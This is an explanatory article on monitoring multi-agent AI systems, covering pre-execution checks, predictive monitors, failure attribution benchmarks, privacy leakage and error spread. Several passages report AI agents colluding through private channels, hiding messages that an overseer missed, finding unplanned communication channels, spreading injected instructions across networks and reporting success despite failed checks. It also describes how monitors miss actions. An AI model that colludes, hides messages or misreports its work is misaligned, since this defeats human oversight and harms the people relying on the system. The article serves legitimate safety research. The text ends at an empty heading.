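# Monitoring multi-agent AI systems: detection after the fact and anticipatory safety mechanisms

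## What counts as monitoring after the fact, and what counts as anticipation?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over several steps, calling tools such as a database or an email account, reading the results and deciding what to do next. A multi-agent system is a group of such agents that exchange messages, share resources or affect one another's work, whether or not anyone designed them to. Operators monitor these systems to find out whether they do what they should, and to step in when they do not. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it functions as intended. The institute adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that their efficacy and limits remain unclear.

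Monitoring can happen at different times. Staff may read the logs a week after the agents have finished. A program may follow the agents as they work and stop them when something goes wrong, or try to stop them just before it does. The usual terms for these arrangements ("real-time", "online", "proactive", "predictive") overlap, and authors use the same term for different things. A single example makes the arrangements easier to tell apart.

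### Five agents and one email

Suppose a company uses five agents to send its retail partners a monthly summary of customer feedback. The company's staff are never allowed to send customers' personal data outside the company.

1. The planner divides the job and asks the database reader for the text of last month's feedback.
2. The database reader runs a query that returns the text, but also the customers' names and phone numbers.
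3. The writer drafts a summary and quotes three complaints, with names and numbers attached.
4. The checker compares the draft with the database rows, finds every quotation accurate and approves it.
5. The sender emails the summary to 400 shops.

The trace is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls, results and, where available, the agents' reasoning. A prefix is the part of the trace recorded so far. After step 3, the prefix contains only the first three steps, so a program reading it cannot determine whether the checker will object later.

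*AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term decisive error for the step whose correction would have turned failure into success. In the example, a narrower query would have saved the run, and so would a draft without names. The paper's formula takes the earliest such step, which is step 2. Step 2 made the leak possible but not certain, because three steps remained in which the writer could have left the names out or the checker could have caught them.

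The company can act before the run begins by giving the database reader an account without access to names and phone numbers, or by restricting the sender to addresses inside the company. A fixed limit like this applies whatever the agents do, so the company doesn't have to predict their next move. But it can also block useful work, since a sender that can only write to colleagues cannot deliver the summary to the shops.

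While the agents are working, a program can check each action after an agent proposes it and before a tool carries it out. The Indian Express describes a basic monitor of this type from METR, an AI safety research organisation, in which one AI system reviews a proposed action. If it judges the action potentially harmful, it pauses the run and passes the case to a person. In the example, this monitor would naturally go just before step 5, when the email has been written but not sent. METR listed ways in which such a check can fail. The action may fall outside the monitor's criteria, never reach the monitor or evade detection, or the human reviewer may wrongly clear it. The checker at step 4 shows the first of these failures, because it is in the right place to catch personal data but was set up only to check accuracy. Chetan Arora, a software researcher at Monash University, told the newspaper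 that a monitoring system "can only be as good as the boundary it checks against".

A program could also act before the sender makes its proposal, in either of two ways. After step 2, it could raise an alarm because the query result already contains data that the planner did not request. After step 3, it could estimate how likely the email is to go out with the names in it. The alarm concerns something already in the record, while the estimate concerns steps that no agent has taken yet.

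After step 5, only review is left. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* classes sending communications as irreversible, along with financial transactions and deleting data, and classes work in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) as reversible. Review can still establish what happened, help the company warn its customers and lead to a better query next month. It can also be automated. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's automated monitor for its internal coding agents works after the fact, but might one day check actions in advance if its delay is reduced. In five months it covered tens of millions of runs, and about 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests by OpenAI staff.

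### An error already made, or one still to come

The word "proactive" is used for both alarms and forecasts. Computer engineers were using it broadly long before AI agents. Salfner's *Proactive Fault Management* (2012), a lecture on dependable systems, used it to cover monitoring, diagnosis, prediction, recovery and preventive maintenance. The newer literature on agents has kept this loose usage.

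Zhang and colleagues, who work with multi-agent teams on mathematics, coding and research tasks, define a form of early detection, although they call it "early failure prediction" in their title. At every step an auditor (their word for the monitor) reads the run so far and either lets it continue or raises an alarm. An alarm must name a decisive error at a step that has already happened, and "continue" means only that no decisive error has appeared yet. In the feedback example, a perfect auditor would stay silent after step 1 and raise the alarm after step 2. This is useful, but it doesn't require the auditor to work out what the writer will do.

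*ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) forecasts rule violations. In its example, a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The agent puts water on to boil, then goes to fetch a parcel from the porch. It has not broken the rule yet, so a monitor that waits for a breach would not report anything for ten minutes. *ProbGuard* uses records of earlier runs to estimate how likely the agent is to stay within the rule, and intervenes when that probability falls below a chosen threshold.

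*PROACT-Agent* (2026) is harder to classify because its guard prevents harm by detecting danger that is already in the context. The guard checks the updated context before each new call to the language model and looks for the first point at which it has become unsafe. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the material that an agent reads, the guard cut the success rate of most targeted attacks from 20.82% to 0.40%. However, it cannot undo a tool call that has already returned a result. Such a guard could stop the writer from seeing the phone numbers, but if it first detected them after step 5, the shops would already have them.

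An alarm is early or late only relative to a particular event. An alarm after step 2 comes after the faulty query but before the email. Anticipation is best defined relative to the harm, so an anticipatory mechanism is any measure meant to act before harm occurs, whether it is a fixed limit, a check before execution or a forecast. Of these, only a forecast requires predicting what the agents will do next.

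### Classical and predictive monitors

Researchers in runtime verification, the branch of computer science that checks programs while they run, made the same distinction earlier. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) explains that classical monitoring tests whether the observed trace satisfies a rule, while predictive runtime verification estimates the probability of future violations. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) apply both ideas to language models and give exact definitions.

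In this formalization, a history *h* is the sequence of inputs and outputs up to now, and a rule is a function *f* that assigns one of three verdicts to every history. The verdict is "violated" if no continuation could still satisfy the rule, "satisfied" if no continuation could still break it, and "undecided" otherwise. A classical monitor is a program that computes *f*. With the rule "no personal data ever leaves the company", it returns "undecided" after each of the first four steps and "violated" after the fifth. All five verdicts are correct, but the monitor doesn't prevent the shops from receiving the phone numbers.

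In the same framework, a log auditor applies *f* to every prefix of a finished trace and returns the list of verdicts. Any online monitor can therefore serve as an auditor, since the only difference is that the monitor judges each prefix during the run. Both uses need a component that turns text into facts such as "this email contains a phone number". Alamdari and colleagues prove that their verdicts are sound if this component never errs, which is a demanding assumption for free text.

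For a predictive monitor they add two ingredients. One is a pattern π, a set of verdict sequences that someone wants to watch for, such as all sequences that contain "violated". The other is a horizon *k*, the number of future steps to consider. Given a finite history, the monitor returns the probability that the pattern appears in the current or next *k* steps. In slightly simplified notation:

P(*h*) = Pr[ ( *f*(*h*), *f*(*h*₁), …, *f*(*h*ₖ) ) ∈ π ]

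Here *h*₁ is the history after one more step and *h*ₖ the history after *k* more. After step 3, the draft contains the names. If the checker approves and the sender sends in seven out of ten possible continuations, the monitor should return 0.7 with *k* = 2. With *k* = 1 it should return 0, because the checker acts next and nothing can leave the company during that step. A dangerous run can therefore look safe if the horizon is too short to include the sender's step.

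The formula includes the current step, so with *k* = 0 the probability is either 1 or 0, depending on whether the rule is already broken, and the predictive monitor does no more than a classical one. The definition gives only a probability, so someone has to choose the threshold at which the monitor stops a run. At 0.5 it would stop this run after step 3, and at 0.8 it would let the run continue.

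Alamdari and colleagues wrote these definitions for a single model whose inner workings the observer cannot see. The definitions extend to the five agents if we treat the whole team as the system and its joint trace as the history, but this requires collecting every agent's messages in one place and in the right order.

### Scoring a monitor

To compare monitors, we have to count their mistakes. Suppose the company runs its five agents 1,000 times on test data, with a monitor that records its alarms but doesn't stop any runs. If it stopped runs, nobody could be certain which of them would have leaked. The figures are invented.

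| | Run leaked data | Run was sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| No alarm | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all runs that contain the problem, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Recall is the share of real problems that the monitor flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound runs on which the monitor raises an alarm, here 90 of 900, or 10%. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, here 80 of 170, or about 47%. More than half of the alarms are therefore wrong, even though the monitor catches four leaks in five, and a lower base rate would reduce precision further. Zhang and colleagues count a sound run as a false alarm if the monitor raises an alarm at any step, so a monitor that gives a verdict at every step has many chances to be wrong.

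Lead time is the interval between an alarm and the harm it warns of, measured in seconds or steps. An alarm after step 2 leaves three steps before the email is out, and one after step 4 leaves one. Whether that is enough depends on who responds. If the remaining agents finish in twenty seconds, a program can block the sender in time, but a staff member who needs ten minutes to open the alert cannot. In driving scenarios, Wang and Wei obtained warnings up to 15.84 seconds before a violation at a threshold that raised no false alarms, and up to 38.66 seconds before at stricter thresholds.

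Papers on prediction often also report the AUROC, the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

### Too slow, or too unreliable

Several groups argue that reacting to failures comes too late. Zhang and colleagues argue that by the time anyone diagnoses a finished run, the agents have used up more resources and may have caused irreversible side effects. Wang and Wei make the same complaint about monitors that work during the run but wait for a rule to be broken, because a rule against collisions is of little help once a collision is unavoidable. Partnership on AI wants automated systems that track agents as they act and can halt them. The summer's incidents, including the attack by OpenAI agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, prompted an article in the German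 magazine t3n, *KI-Agenten* (2026). It reports that authorities in the EU and the US are also asking for real-time monitoring, although common agent software does not reliably supply the data for it.

Others doubt that the forecasts are good enough to act on. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) built a monitor with an AUROC of 0.94 and let it interrupt agents it predicted would fail; one model's success rate fell by 26 percentage points. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) compared runs of the same task by the same model and found that early monitors had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.55, little or no better than guessing. Shi and Assunção (2026) conclude in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* that predictors for coding agents mostly detect hard problems and weak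 models, and use almost no information from the run itself.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two camps have mostly forecast different things. The sceptics tested single agents and tried to predict whether an agent would complete its task, such as repairing a piece of software. Wang and Wei also tested single agents, but they tried to predict violations of stated safety rules, whose warning signs (a lit stove, an empty kitchen) a program can observe directly. Neither camp tested a team like the five agents. In that team, a forecast made after step 3 can use the names in the draft. After step 1, the trace of a run that will leak may look exactly like that of one that will not, and a forecast made then can be little more than the base rate.

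## What can a review find once a multi-agent run has ended?

Once the email has reached the 400 shops, a reviewer knows how the run ended and has the complete trace. The reviewer still has to find out what kind of mistake the agents made, which agent made it and at which step. Researchers call the search for the agent and the step "failure attribution".

### From five logs to one trace

Each agent and each tool leaves its own records. *Dream2Discern* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical format, where every record names its source (an agent, a user, a tool or the environment) and contains the message, action or observation from that source. Practitioners surveyed for *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) stressed that traces should capture reasoning steps and changes of state across agents, such as a file that one agent saves and another later opens.

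To join these records, the software can give each one a run number, a time and a pointer to the record that prompted it. The database reader's query points back to the planner's request, and the writer's draft points back to the query result. Times alone can mislead. If the writer had copied the three complaints from an old file and finished the draft just after the query result arrived, a log sorted by time would suggest that the names came from the query, while the pointers would lead to the file. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, go further and turn the flat log into a graph of causes before attributing the failure.

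Once the trace is in order, the reviewer can work backwards from the harm, using the names to follow the email back to the draft and then to the query result. The planner had asked only for the text, so the first mismatch between a request and its result is at step 2.

Real traces are rarely this short, and an error may surface long after an agent makes it. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents that had to find the region with the highest sales of infant formula in the first quarter of 2024 and wrongly answered "North". One model that reviewed the run attributed the failure to a coding error at step 6. The actual cause was at step 2, where the web agent had fetched a file with the wrong date, but the evidence for this appeared only at step 11. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* similarly explains that teams are hard to debug because agents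 can pass a failure along to one another, which masks where it started.

### Sorting failures into kinds

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, a taxonomy of multi-agent failures built from traces of runs. Six experts read about 150 traces from five agent frameworks, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, and noted every kind of failure until further reading added nothing new. This took each expert over 20 hours. Three annotators then labelled five traces at a time, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. After three rounds they reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

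The team then gave the definitions and some labelled examples to OpenAI's o1 model, which labelled the full collection of 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. On traces that the experts had also labelled, o1 found 77% of the failures, and 83% of the failures it reported were right. The taxonomy has 14 failure modes in three categories:

| Category | Share | Examples of failure modes |
|---|---|---|
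| System design issues | 44.2% | Disobeying the task specification, repeating steps, not knowing when to stop |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 32.3% | Withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, failing to ask for clarification |
| Task verification | 23.5% | Stopping too early, checking the result incompletely or wrongly |

The shares add up to 100%, so they describe the mix of failures, not how often runs fail. Between 41% and 86.7% of runs failed, depending on the framework. The mix depends on the sample. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an earlier count of just over 200 traces, in which the shares were 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%, in the same order. Most of the traces also come from GPT-4-generation models, and newer models may fail in different proportions.

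Many failures fit more than one label. In one of the traces, a supervisor agent told a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent had opened documentation that specified a phone number, but it reported only that the login details were wrong, and the supervisor never asked why. Cemri and colleagues label this "information withholding", although the supervisor's failure to ask has its own label. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per failure because causes can interact.

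MAST also has gaps when agents belong to different owners. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST's traces came from systems with a shared orchestrator and workspace. If each agent keeps a private context, some MAST modes, such as a reset of the shared conversation, cannot occur. MAST would also need other modes, such as a team's failure to discover that one of its members has the capability it needs.

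A label that describes a failure may not explain it. *ProbeAgent* (2026) gives the example of a missing output file. The agent may have finished its calculation but never tried to export the result, or it may have tried to write the file and failed. These two failures look the same to the user but need different repairs.

### Naming the agent and the step

The Who&When benchmark, published in 2025, tests whether a language model can identify the responsible agent and the decisive error in a failed run. It draws on 127 multi-agent systems, some built by hand and some generated by an algorithm. *DeFA* (2026) counts 184 failed runs in the benchmark. Human annotators marked both the agent and the error in each run.

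The paper tested three ways of prompting a model to find the error in a log. The model can read the whole log at once and name an agent and a step, read one step at a time and stop at the first one it judges decisive, or do a binary search, repeatedly choosing the half that it thinks contains the error until one step is left. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step. Reading the whole log was better for finding the agent and reading step by step was better for finding the step, with binary search in between.

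The step is harder to find than the agent because one agent may act dozens of times in a run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that a reviewer can pick the wrong step and still get credit for identifying the right agent. In the feedback example, each agent acts only once, so identifying the agent also identifies the step.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried to improve on prompting by training a model for the task, which required many more labelled failures than people had produced. Their AgenTracer pipeline generates these automatically. An analyser model, given the right answer, goes through a failed run from the beginning and proposes a small correction to one step at a time, and the system reruns the steps that follow. The pipeline labels the first step whose correction makes the run succeed as the decisive error. It also corrupts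 a step in successful runs and keeps the runs that then fail. This produced more than 2,000 labelled runs from six multi-agent frameworks.

The researchers then trained a model with 8 billion parameters to name the agent and the step. Half of its reward depended on the agent and half on the step. A guess one step off earned about 0.61 of the step reward, and a guess two steps off earned about 0.14. The table shows results on Who&When for reviewers that read the whole log and were not given the right answer to the task.

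| Reviewer | Agent, hand-built systems | Step, hand-built systems | Agent, generated systems | Step, generated systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.93% | 3.44% | 59.52% | 21.90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.44% | 6.90% | 65.08% | 29.52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.00% | 18.97% | 51.11% | 38.83% |
| AgenTracer-8B | 63.82% | 20.68% | 63.73% | 37.30% |

On the hand-built systems, the trained model was clearly better at finding the agent and slightly better at finding the step. On the generated systems, DeepSeek-R1 was slightly better than it at finding the agent, and Claude Sonnet 4 was slightly better at finding the step. Feeding the trained model's diagnoses back into three multi-agent systems for further attempts still raised performance by between 4.8% and 14.2%.

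General-purpose models from 2026 still struggle to identify the step that caused a failure. In *ReCast* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash each read the logs step by step. Depending on the model and the set of runs, they found the right step in 11% to 32% of cases on Who&When and on TraceElephant, a benchmark introduced in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026). The comparison leaves out the strongest models of autumn 2026. Specialised methods do better. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) models how errors spread between agents and claims the best step accuracy on both parts of Who&When, ahead of the causal graphs of Wang and colleagues. Still, every method it compares is much less accurate at identifying the step than at identifying the agent.

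These scores are strict, since a guess one step off counts as wrong. A guess within three steps would still help a developer searching a log of 100 steps, and *DeFA* also reports accuracy with that tolerance.

Other problems make the scores look better than they should. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying a successful run exactly up to some step and injecting one error there. This makes the error's position certain, but a planted error can look different from a natural one. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in this benchmark that help predict the labels. It also found that in AFTraj, a dataset with both planted and natural errors, the mix of the two determines how methods rank.

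### Replace a step and run it again

A reviewer who only reads the trace cannot be sure that a narrower query would have prevented the leak. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a label assigned by reading a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it. For example, they cite Cemri and colleagues' finding that verification failures are also frequent in successful runs. They want researchers to restore the system to an earlier state, change only the suspected cause, and run the agents from that point.

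AgenTracer's labels rest on a test of this kind. Let Ω(τ) be 1 if run τ succeeded and 0 if it failed, and let R(τ, *t*) be the run that results from correcting step *t* and rerunning everything after it. In this notation, the decisive error of a failed run is:

*t*\* = min { *t* : Ω(τ) = 0 and Ω(R(τ, *t*)) = 1 }

(The formula printed in the paper swaps the two outcomes, but the algorithm uses them in this order.)

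The company applies the test to the five agents. It repeats each rerun ten times in a sandbox because language models do not always respond the same way. The figures are invented.

| Change to the run | Reruns that leak |
|---|---|
| No change, restarted after step 2 | 6 of 10 |
| Step 2: the query returns only the text | 0 of 10 |
| Step 3: the draft leaves out names and numbers | 0 of 10 |
| Step 4: the checker rejects the draft and the writer revises it | 1 of 10 |

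In the first row, which is the control, the writer happens to leave the names out in four reruns out of ten, so a single sound rerun after a correction would prove little. *Dream2Discern* shows how easily outcomes can change. It edited an action or a tool response in recorded runs and let the agents continue, and 85.7% of the verified continuations from failed runs succeeded. Without unedited reruns for comparison, such a success does not establish that the edited step caused the original failure. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore resamples a step many times and measures how far the distribution of outcomes shifts. So far its validation rests on synthetic cases with known causes.

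In the table, corrections at three steps each prevent all or nearly all of the leaks. The rule selects step 2 by convention, because it comes first, and this doesn't make the writer's mistake less serious. The result also depends on what counts as a correction. If the analyser rewrote the planner's request as "text only, no names or numbers", that would probably prevent the leak too, and the test would attribute the leak to step 1, although the planner made no mistake.

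The test can fail when a run contains more than one error. In the original leak, correcting either the query or the draft was enough to prevent it. Suppose instead that the draft contains names and the sender also attaches an old file of customers' phone numbers. Correcting only one of these would still leak customer data, so the test finds no decisive error. The reviewer would have to try corrections in combination, and a run of *n* steps has 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, which is 31 for five steps and more than a billion for thirty.

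*Causal Agent Replay* handles interacting errors by estimating their Shapley values, a measure from game theory that averages each participant's contribution over every possible order. If we consider only the query and the draft in the original leak, each gets half the blame, because whichever correction comes first prevents the leak. The draft and the attached file also get half each, because whichever correction comes last prevents the leak. The shares are the same in both cases, even though the company can stop the original leak with one repair but needs two if the sender attaches the file.

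Even the single-step test takes a lot of computation. Correcting each step of a 100-step run in turn and rerunning the steps after it takes up to 4,950 further steps, or 49,500 with ten repetitions. AgenTracer avoids some of these reruns by stopping at the first correction that works.

The reruns also need a faithful copy of the environment, since the company can't email 400 shops again to test a theory. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested how faithful such copies are, using a fixed script in place of a language model. They saved 24 states of a benchmark environment in which tools fail at random, then compared restored runs with the live ones. Restored runs diverged from the live ones for 9 of the 24 states at a tool failure rate of 5%, and for 20 at a rate of 20%, even though the saved states were identical byte for byte. The restored copies agreed with one another, so comparing only those copies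 would have missed the problem. The snapshot had left out the system's position in its sequence of random numbers, and saving that position removed every divergence. The divergences didn't change the final score of any run, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether they would affect what a language model does.

Some methods rerun a failed run mainly to repair it. *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They can Learn From Failures* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentDebug, which looks for the first error that led to later ones. Its error taxonomy covers memory, reflection, planning, action and the surrounding system. As Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe it, AgentDebug then restarts from the critical step with feedback. The failed runs in its dataset come from household tasks, general research questions and online shopping. They involve single agents with several modules, so the results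 may not carry over to teams of agents. A successful retry also leaves the cause uncertain, because good feedback can help a run succeed even if the diagnosis was wrong.

### Known outcomes and missing records

A reviewer's main advantage over a monitor watching the run is knowing the outcome. After step 4, the checker's approval looked reassuring, and only the leak gave anyone a reason to ask what the checker had been testing for.

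Runs with known outcomes can also be used to train monitors that work during a run. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang and colleagues turn each failed run into two examples: the prefix just before the decisive error, labeled "continue", and the prefix that includes it, labeled "alarm". In the feedback example, these would be the traces after step 1 and step 2. For natural failures, language models propose which step was the decisive error and check one another's proposals. If they choose the wrong step, the monitor learns to raise its alarm in the wrong place. Collecting this data also takes time. In *Dream2Discern*, running the agents and verifying the outcome took tens of seconds per run.

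Identifying the step that caused a failure is not enough to establish accountability. The database reader made the decisive error, but someone had given it an account with access to names and phone numbers, and someone had set up the checker to test only for accuracy. A test that replaces steps in the trace cannot identify these decisions because they came before the run. Cemri and colleagues found a design fault of this kind in ChatDev, a system in which agents play roles in a software company. The agent playing the product chief could end a discussion without the chief executive's consent. Giving the chief executive agent the final say raised the task success rate by 9.4%.

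Reviewers cannot take the phone numbers back from the shops, and a review may not even begin if nobody notices that something went wrong. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* describes agents that report success although the checks on their output have failed. Reviewers also cannot reconstruct events that no one recorded. If the sender had also saved the summary in a public folder that the logging software did not cover, the trace would look the same, and reviewers would wrongly conclude that only the 400 shops had received the phone numbers.

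## Why does monitoring become harder as agents are added?

One person can read the trace of the five feedback agents in a few minutes. With hundreds of agents there is more to read and less time to react, and harm can arise between agents as well as inside one of them. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, argue that no mature infrastructure yet exists for monitoring agents in real time at the volume at which companies use them. Arguments of this kind rest on three conditions that a reactive monitor has to meet:

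- Time: detecting a problem, deciding what to do and stopping the agents must together take less time than the agents need to cause irreversible harm.
- Capacity: monitors must not raise more alarms than the reviewers can examine.
- Visibility: the harm must show in the records that the monitor receives.

An operator can test all three. The time condition, for example, is an inequality between durations that the operator can measure in drills:

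*t*(detect) + *t*(decide) + *t*(stop) < *t*(harm)

Srikumar and Nguyen report that in March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. If someone had copied the data in the first minute, even a response within five minutes would have been too late. A fast monitor also achieves little if nobody reads its alarm until the next morning, and even a large team of reviewers cannot respond to an event that was never logged.

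### Possible links and links in use

Each of *n* agents can pair with *n* − 1 others, which gives *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible links when each pair is counted once. If one agent is the coordinator and the others communicate only with it, they use *n* − 1 of these links.

| Agents | Possible links | Links with one coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 4 |
| 25 | 300 | 24 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 99 |
| 1,200 | 719,400 | 1,199 |

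Going from 5 agents to 1,200 multiplies the number of agents by 240 and the number of possible links by almost 72,000. The monitor's workload doesn't have to grow as fast as the number of possible links, because most systems use few of them. The feedback team uses five of its ten possible links: planner to reader, reader to writer, writer to checker, checker to sender, and reader to checker, because the checker also sees the database rows. If each agent has four contacts, the number of links used grows in proportion to the number of agents, reaching 2,400 for 1,200 agents.

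A shared message board needs only 1,200 connections, one per agent, and lets a monitor read every post in one place. But each post may influence 1,199 readers, and the monitor still has to work out which of them acted on it.

How the agents are linked affects the harm as well as the monitoring workload. *MAMA*, an experiment summarised in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), compared six network shapes. Agents leaked more personal data from memory when the network was denser or more centralised, and when the attacker was fewer links from the target.

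A designer can limit the number of links between agents by fixing them in advance. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a taxonomy of risks published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) suggest that open networks may instead become larger, faster and denser, because operators can copy software agents easily, the agents exchange information quickly, and general-purpose agents can deal with many kinds of partner. They also warn that a system can work as intended when tested alone and still contribute to harm across the network.

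### A rule that only the group can break

Suppose the company lets its database reader retrieve phone numbers because that agent also handles delivery questions. The sender may email the shops. Neither permission is a problem alone, but customers' data must never pass from the reader to the sender. One month, the reader saves a table with the numbers in a shared folder, and the sender attaches the table to the summary.

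| Event | Check of that agent's permissions | Check of the joint trace |
|---|---|---|
| Reader retrieves phone numbers | Allowed | No violation yet |
| Reader saves them in a shared file | Allowed | No violation yet |
| Sender opens the file | Allowed | Violation: private data has reached the sender |
| Sender emails the file | Allowed | Rule already broken |

Five separate monitors, each checking one agent against its own permissions, would not raise an alarm. A monitor that follows the file through the joint trace could raise one before the email is sent, but it would need both agents' records and would have to detect that the file contains the numbers from the query.

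Tracking a file doesn't help if no single agent holds the secret. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) tests this situation with invented scenarios in which no agent can observe a sensitive attribute, such as a person's identity or medical condition, but an adversary can reconstruct it by combining several agents' answers. The experimenters gave the adversary a correct plan for its questions, so the results approximate the worst case. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* cites earlier work in which prompting agents to reason step by step blocked only 31% to 39% of such reconstructions.

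Limits on how much each agent leaks cannot rule out a larger leak from the agents together. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measures the leakage of agent *i* as I(*O*ᵢ; *S*ᵢ), the amount of information that its output *O*ᵢ gives about its secret *S*ᵢ. The paper shows that a chain of agents can leak significantly more than one would expect from the limits on its individual agents. In a small example that is not from the paper, one agent publishes the result of a coin toss. A second agent, who knows the toss, publishes the same result if a customer is healthy and the opposite if the customer is ill. Each output alone gives no information about the customer, but anyone who compares the two learns whether the customer is ill.

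The survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) concludes that controls on individual steps address leakage that results from combining information less than any other privacy outcome it covers. Many systems also lack the records needed to check those steps together. In the 4,979 traces of *AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark for privacy in multi-agent systems, 41.7% of violations occurred in internal channels while the final output passed inspection. The leakage rate was 68.8% for messages between agents and 46.7% for shared memory. None of the frameworks studied could intercept messages between agents.

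### How quickly an error spreads

Hammond and colleagues discuss errors that spread from agent to agent. In their own small experiment, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles and answered ten factual questions about each article after every rewrite. It got about 96% right at first and fewer than 60% by the eighth rewrite. They also describe an attack in which one manipulated image spread "infectious" instructions through simulated networks of up to a million agents. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of infected agents doubled every round, for example, it would take 11 rounds to reach 1,200 agents and 20 to reach a million.

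Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, measured how such errors spread through teams built with common agent frameworks. They planted one false claim and counted an agent as having adopted it if its output stated the claim or depended on it. On average, 82% to 100% of the agents had adopted the claim by the end, depending on how the team was connected.

To describe the spread, they adapt a model from epidemiology. Let *s*ᵢ(*t*) be the probability that agent *i* has adopted the error in round *t*. Then:

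*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ) *s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) · [ 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β *s*ⱼ(*t*)) ]

The product runs over all agents *j* whose output agent *i* reads. β is the chance that an agent who holds the error passes it on to a given reader in one round, and δ is the chance of dropping it again. For a decentralised network, Xie and colleagues estimated β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. Putting these values into the formula for five agents who all read one another, with one of them wrong at the start, gives:

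| Round | Share holding the error, 5 agents | Share holding the error, 20 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5% |
| 1 | 49% | 40% |
| 2 | 78% | 96% |
| 3 | 92% | over 96% |

The larger team starts with a smaller share of wrong agents but has a larger share by round 2, because each agent receives the error from more of the other agents. This calculation assumes that β stays the same as the team grows, which may be wrong if agents give each message less attention when they receive more of them. A monitor that inspects messages before delivery can still stop the error in round 1, but most of the team is already wrong by the time a monitor reports after two rounds.

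The model also gives an early warning when βρ > δ, the condition under which an error tends to grow. Here ρ is the spectral radius of the network, which measures how strongly its connections can amplify something that circulates. When *n* agents all read one another, ρ is *n* − 1. In a strict one-way chain, ρ is zero, so the model gives no warning, although an error by the first agent can still reach the last. Operators of teams like the feedback agents would need to check the chain directly.

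### Unwanted cooperation

Agents can also work together against the system's purpose. Hammond and colleagues call unwanted cooperation between AI systems collusion, and stress that it can arise without developers intending it. They cite German petrol stations, which began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017. Margins then rose by 28% where two stations competed and by 9% across markets with more than one station. Each program set only its own station's prices, so an inspector would have to compare stations to notice the pattern.

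In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested nineteen language models on cooperative tasks, such as assigning software tickets or arranging hospital patient transfers. They opened a private channel between two agents and watched whether the pair began to work against the group's goal. Most models showed some tendency to do so without being told to collude. Some of this behaviour was mild. In one message quoted in the paper, an agent merely claims a high-priority task and suggests that the two avoid duplicating work.

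The researchers looked for collusion by having a language model judge the agents' messages and by calculating regret, a measure of the damage done by their actions. If the group's best possible plan scores 10 points and the pair's choices lower the result to 7, the regret is 3. The two methods could disagree. Agents often agreed to collude in their messages but then chose harmless actions, which the paper calls "collusion on paper". Other pairs did damage that was not evident from their messages. A monitor that reads only messages would raise false alarms about the first kind of agent and miss the second. Measuring regret avoids both errors, but it requires a known best result, or at least a comparable run without collusion. The benchmark provides this baseline, but companies usually don't have one for ordinary office tasks.

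Agents may also find channels that no designer planned. OpenAI's agents did this before the attack on Hugging Face, and The Indian Express quotes Arora's assessment that none of them looked suspicious individually. Even permitted text can carry hidden messages. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment in which, in 26% of attempts, GPT-4 hid a message in innocent-looking text and an equally capable overseer missed it. They call discussion of groups of advanced AI agents developing their own goals necessarily speculative, and have no case study of it.

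### Who holds the records, and who pays for them

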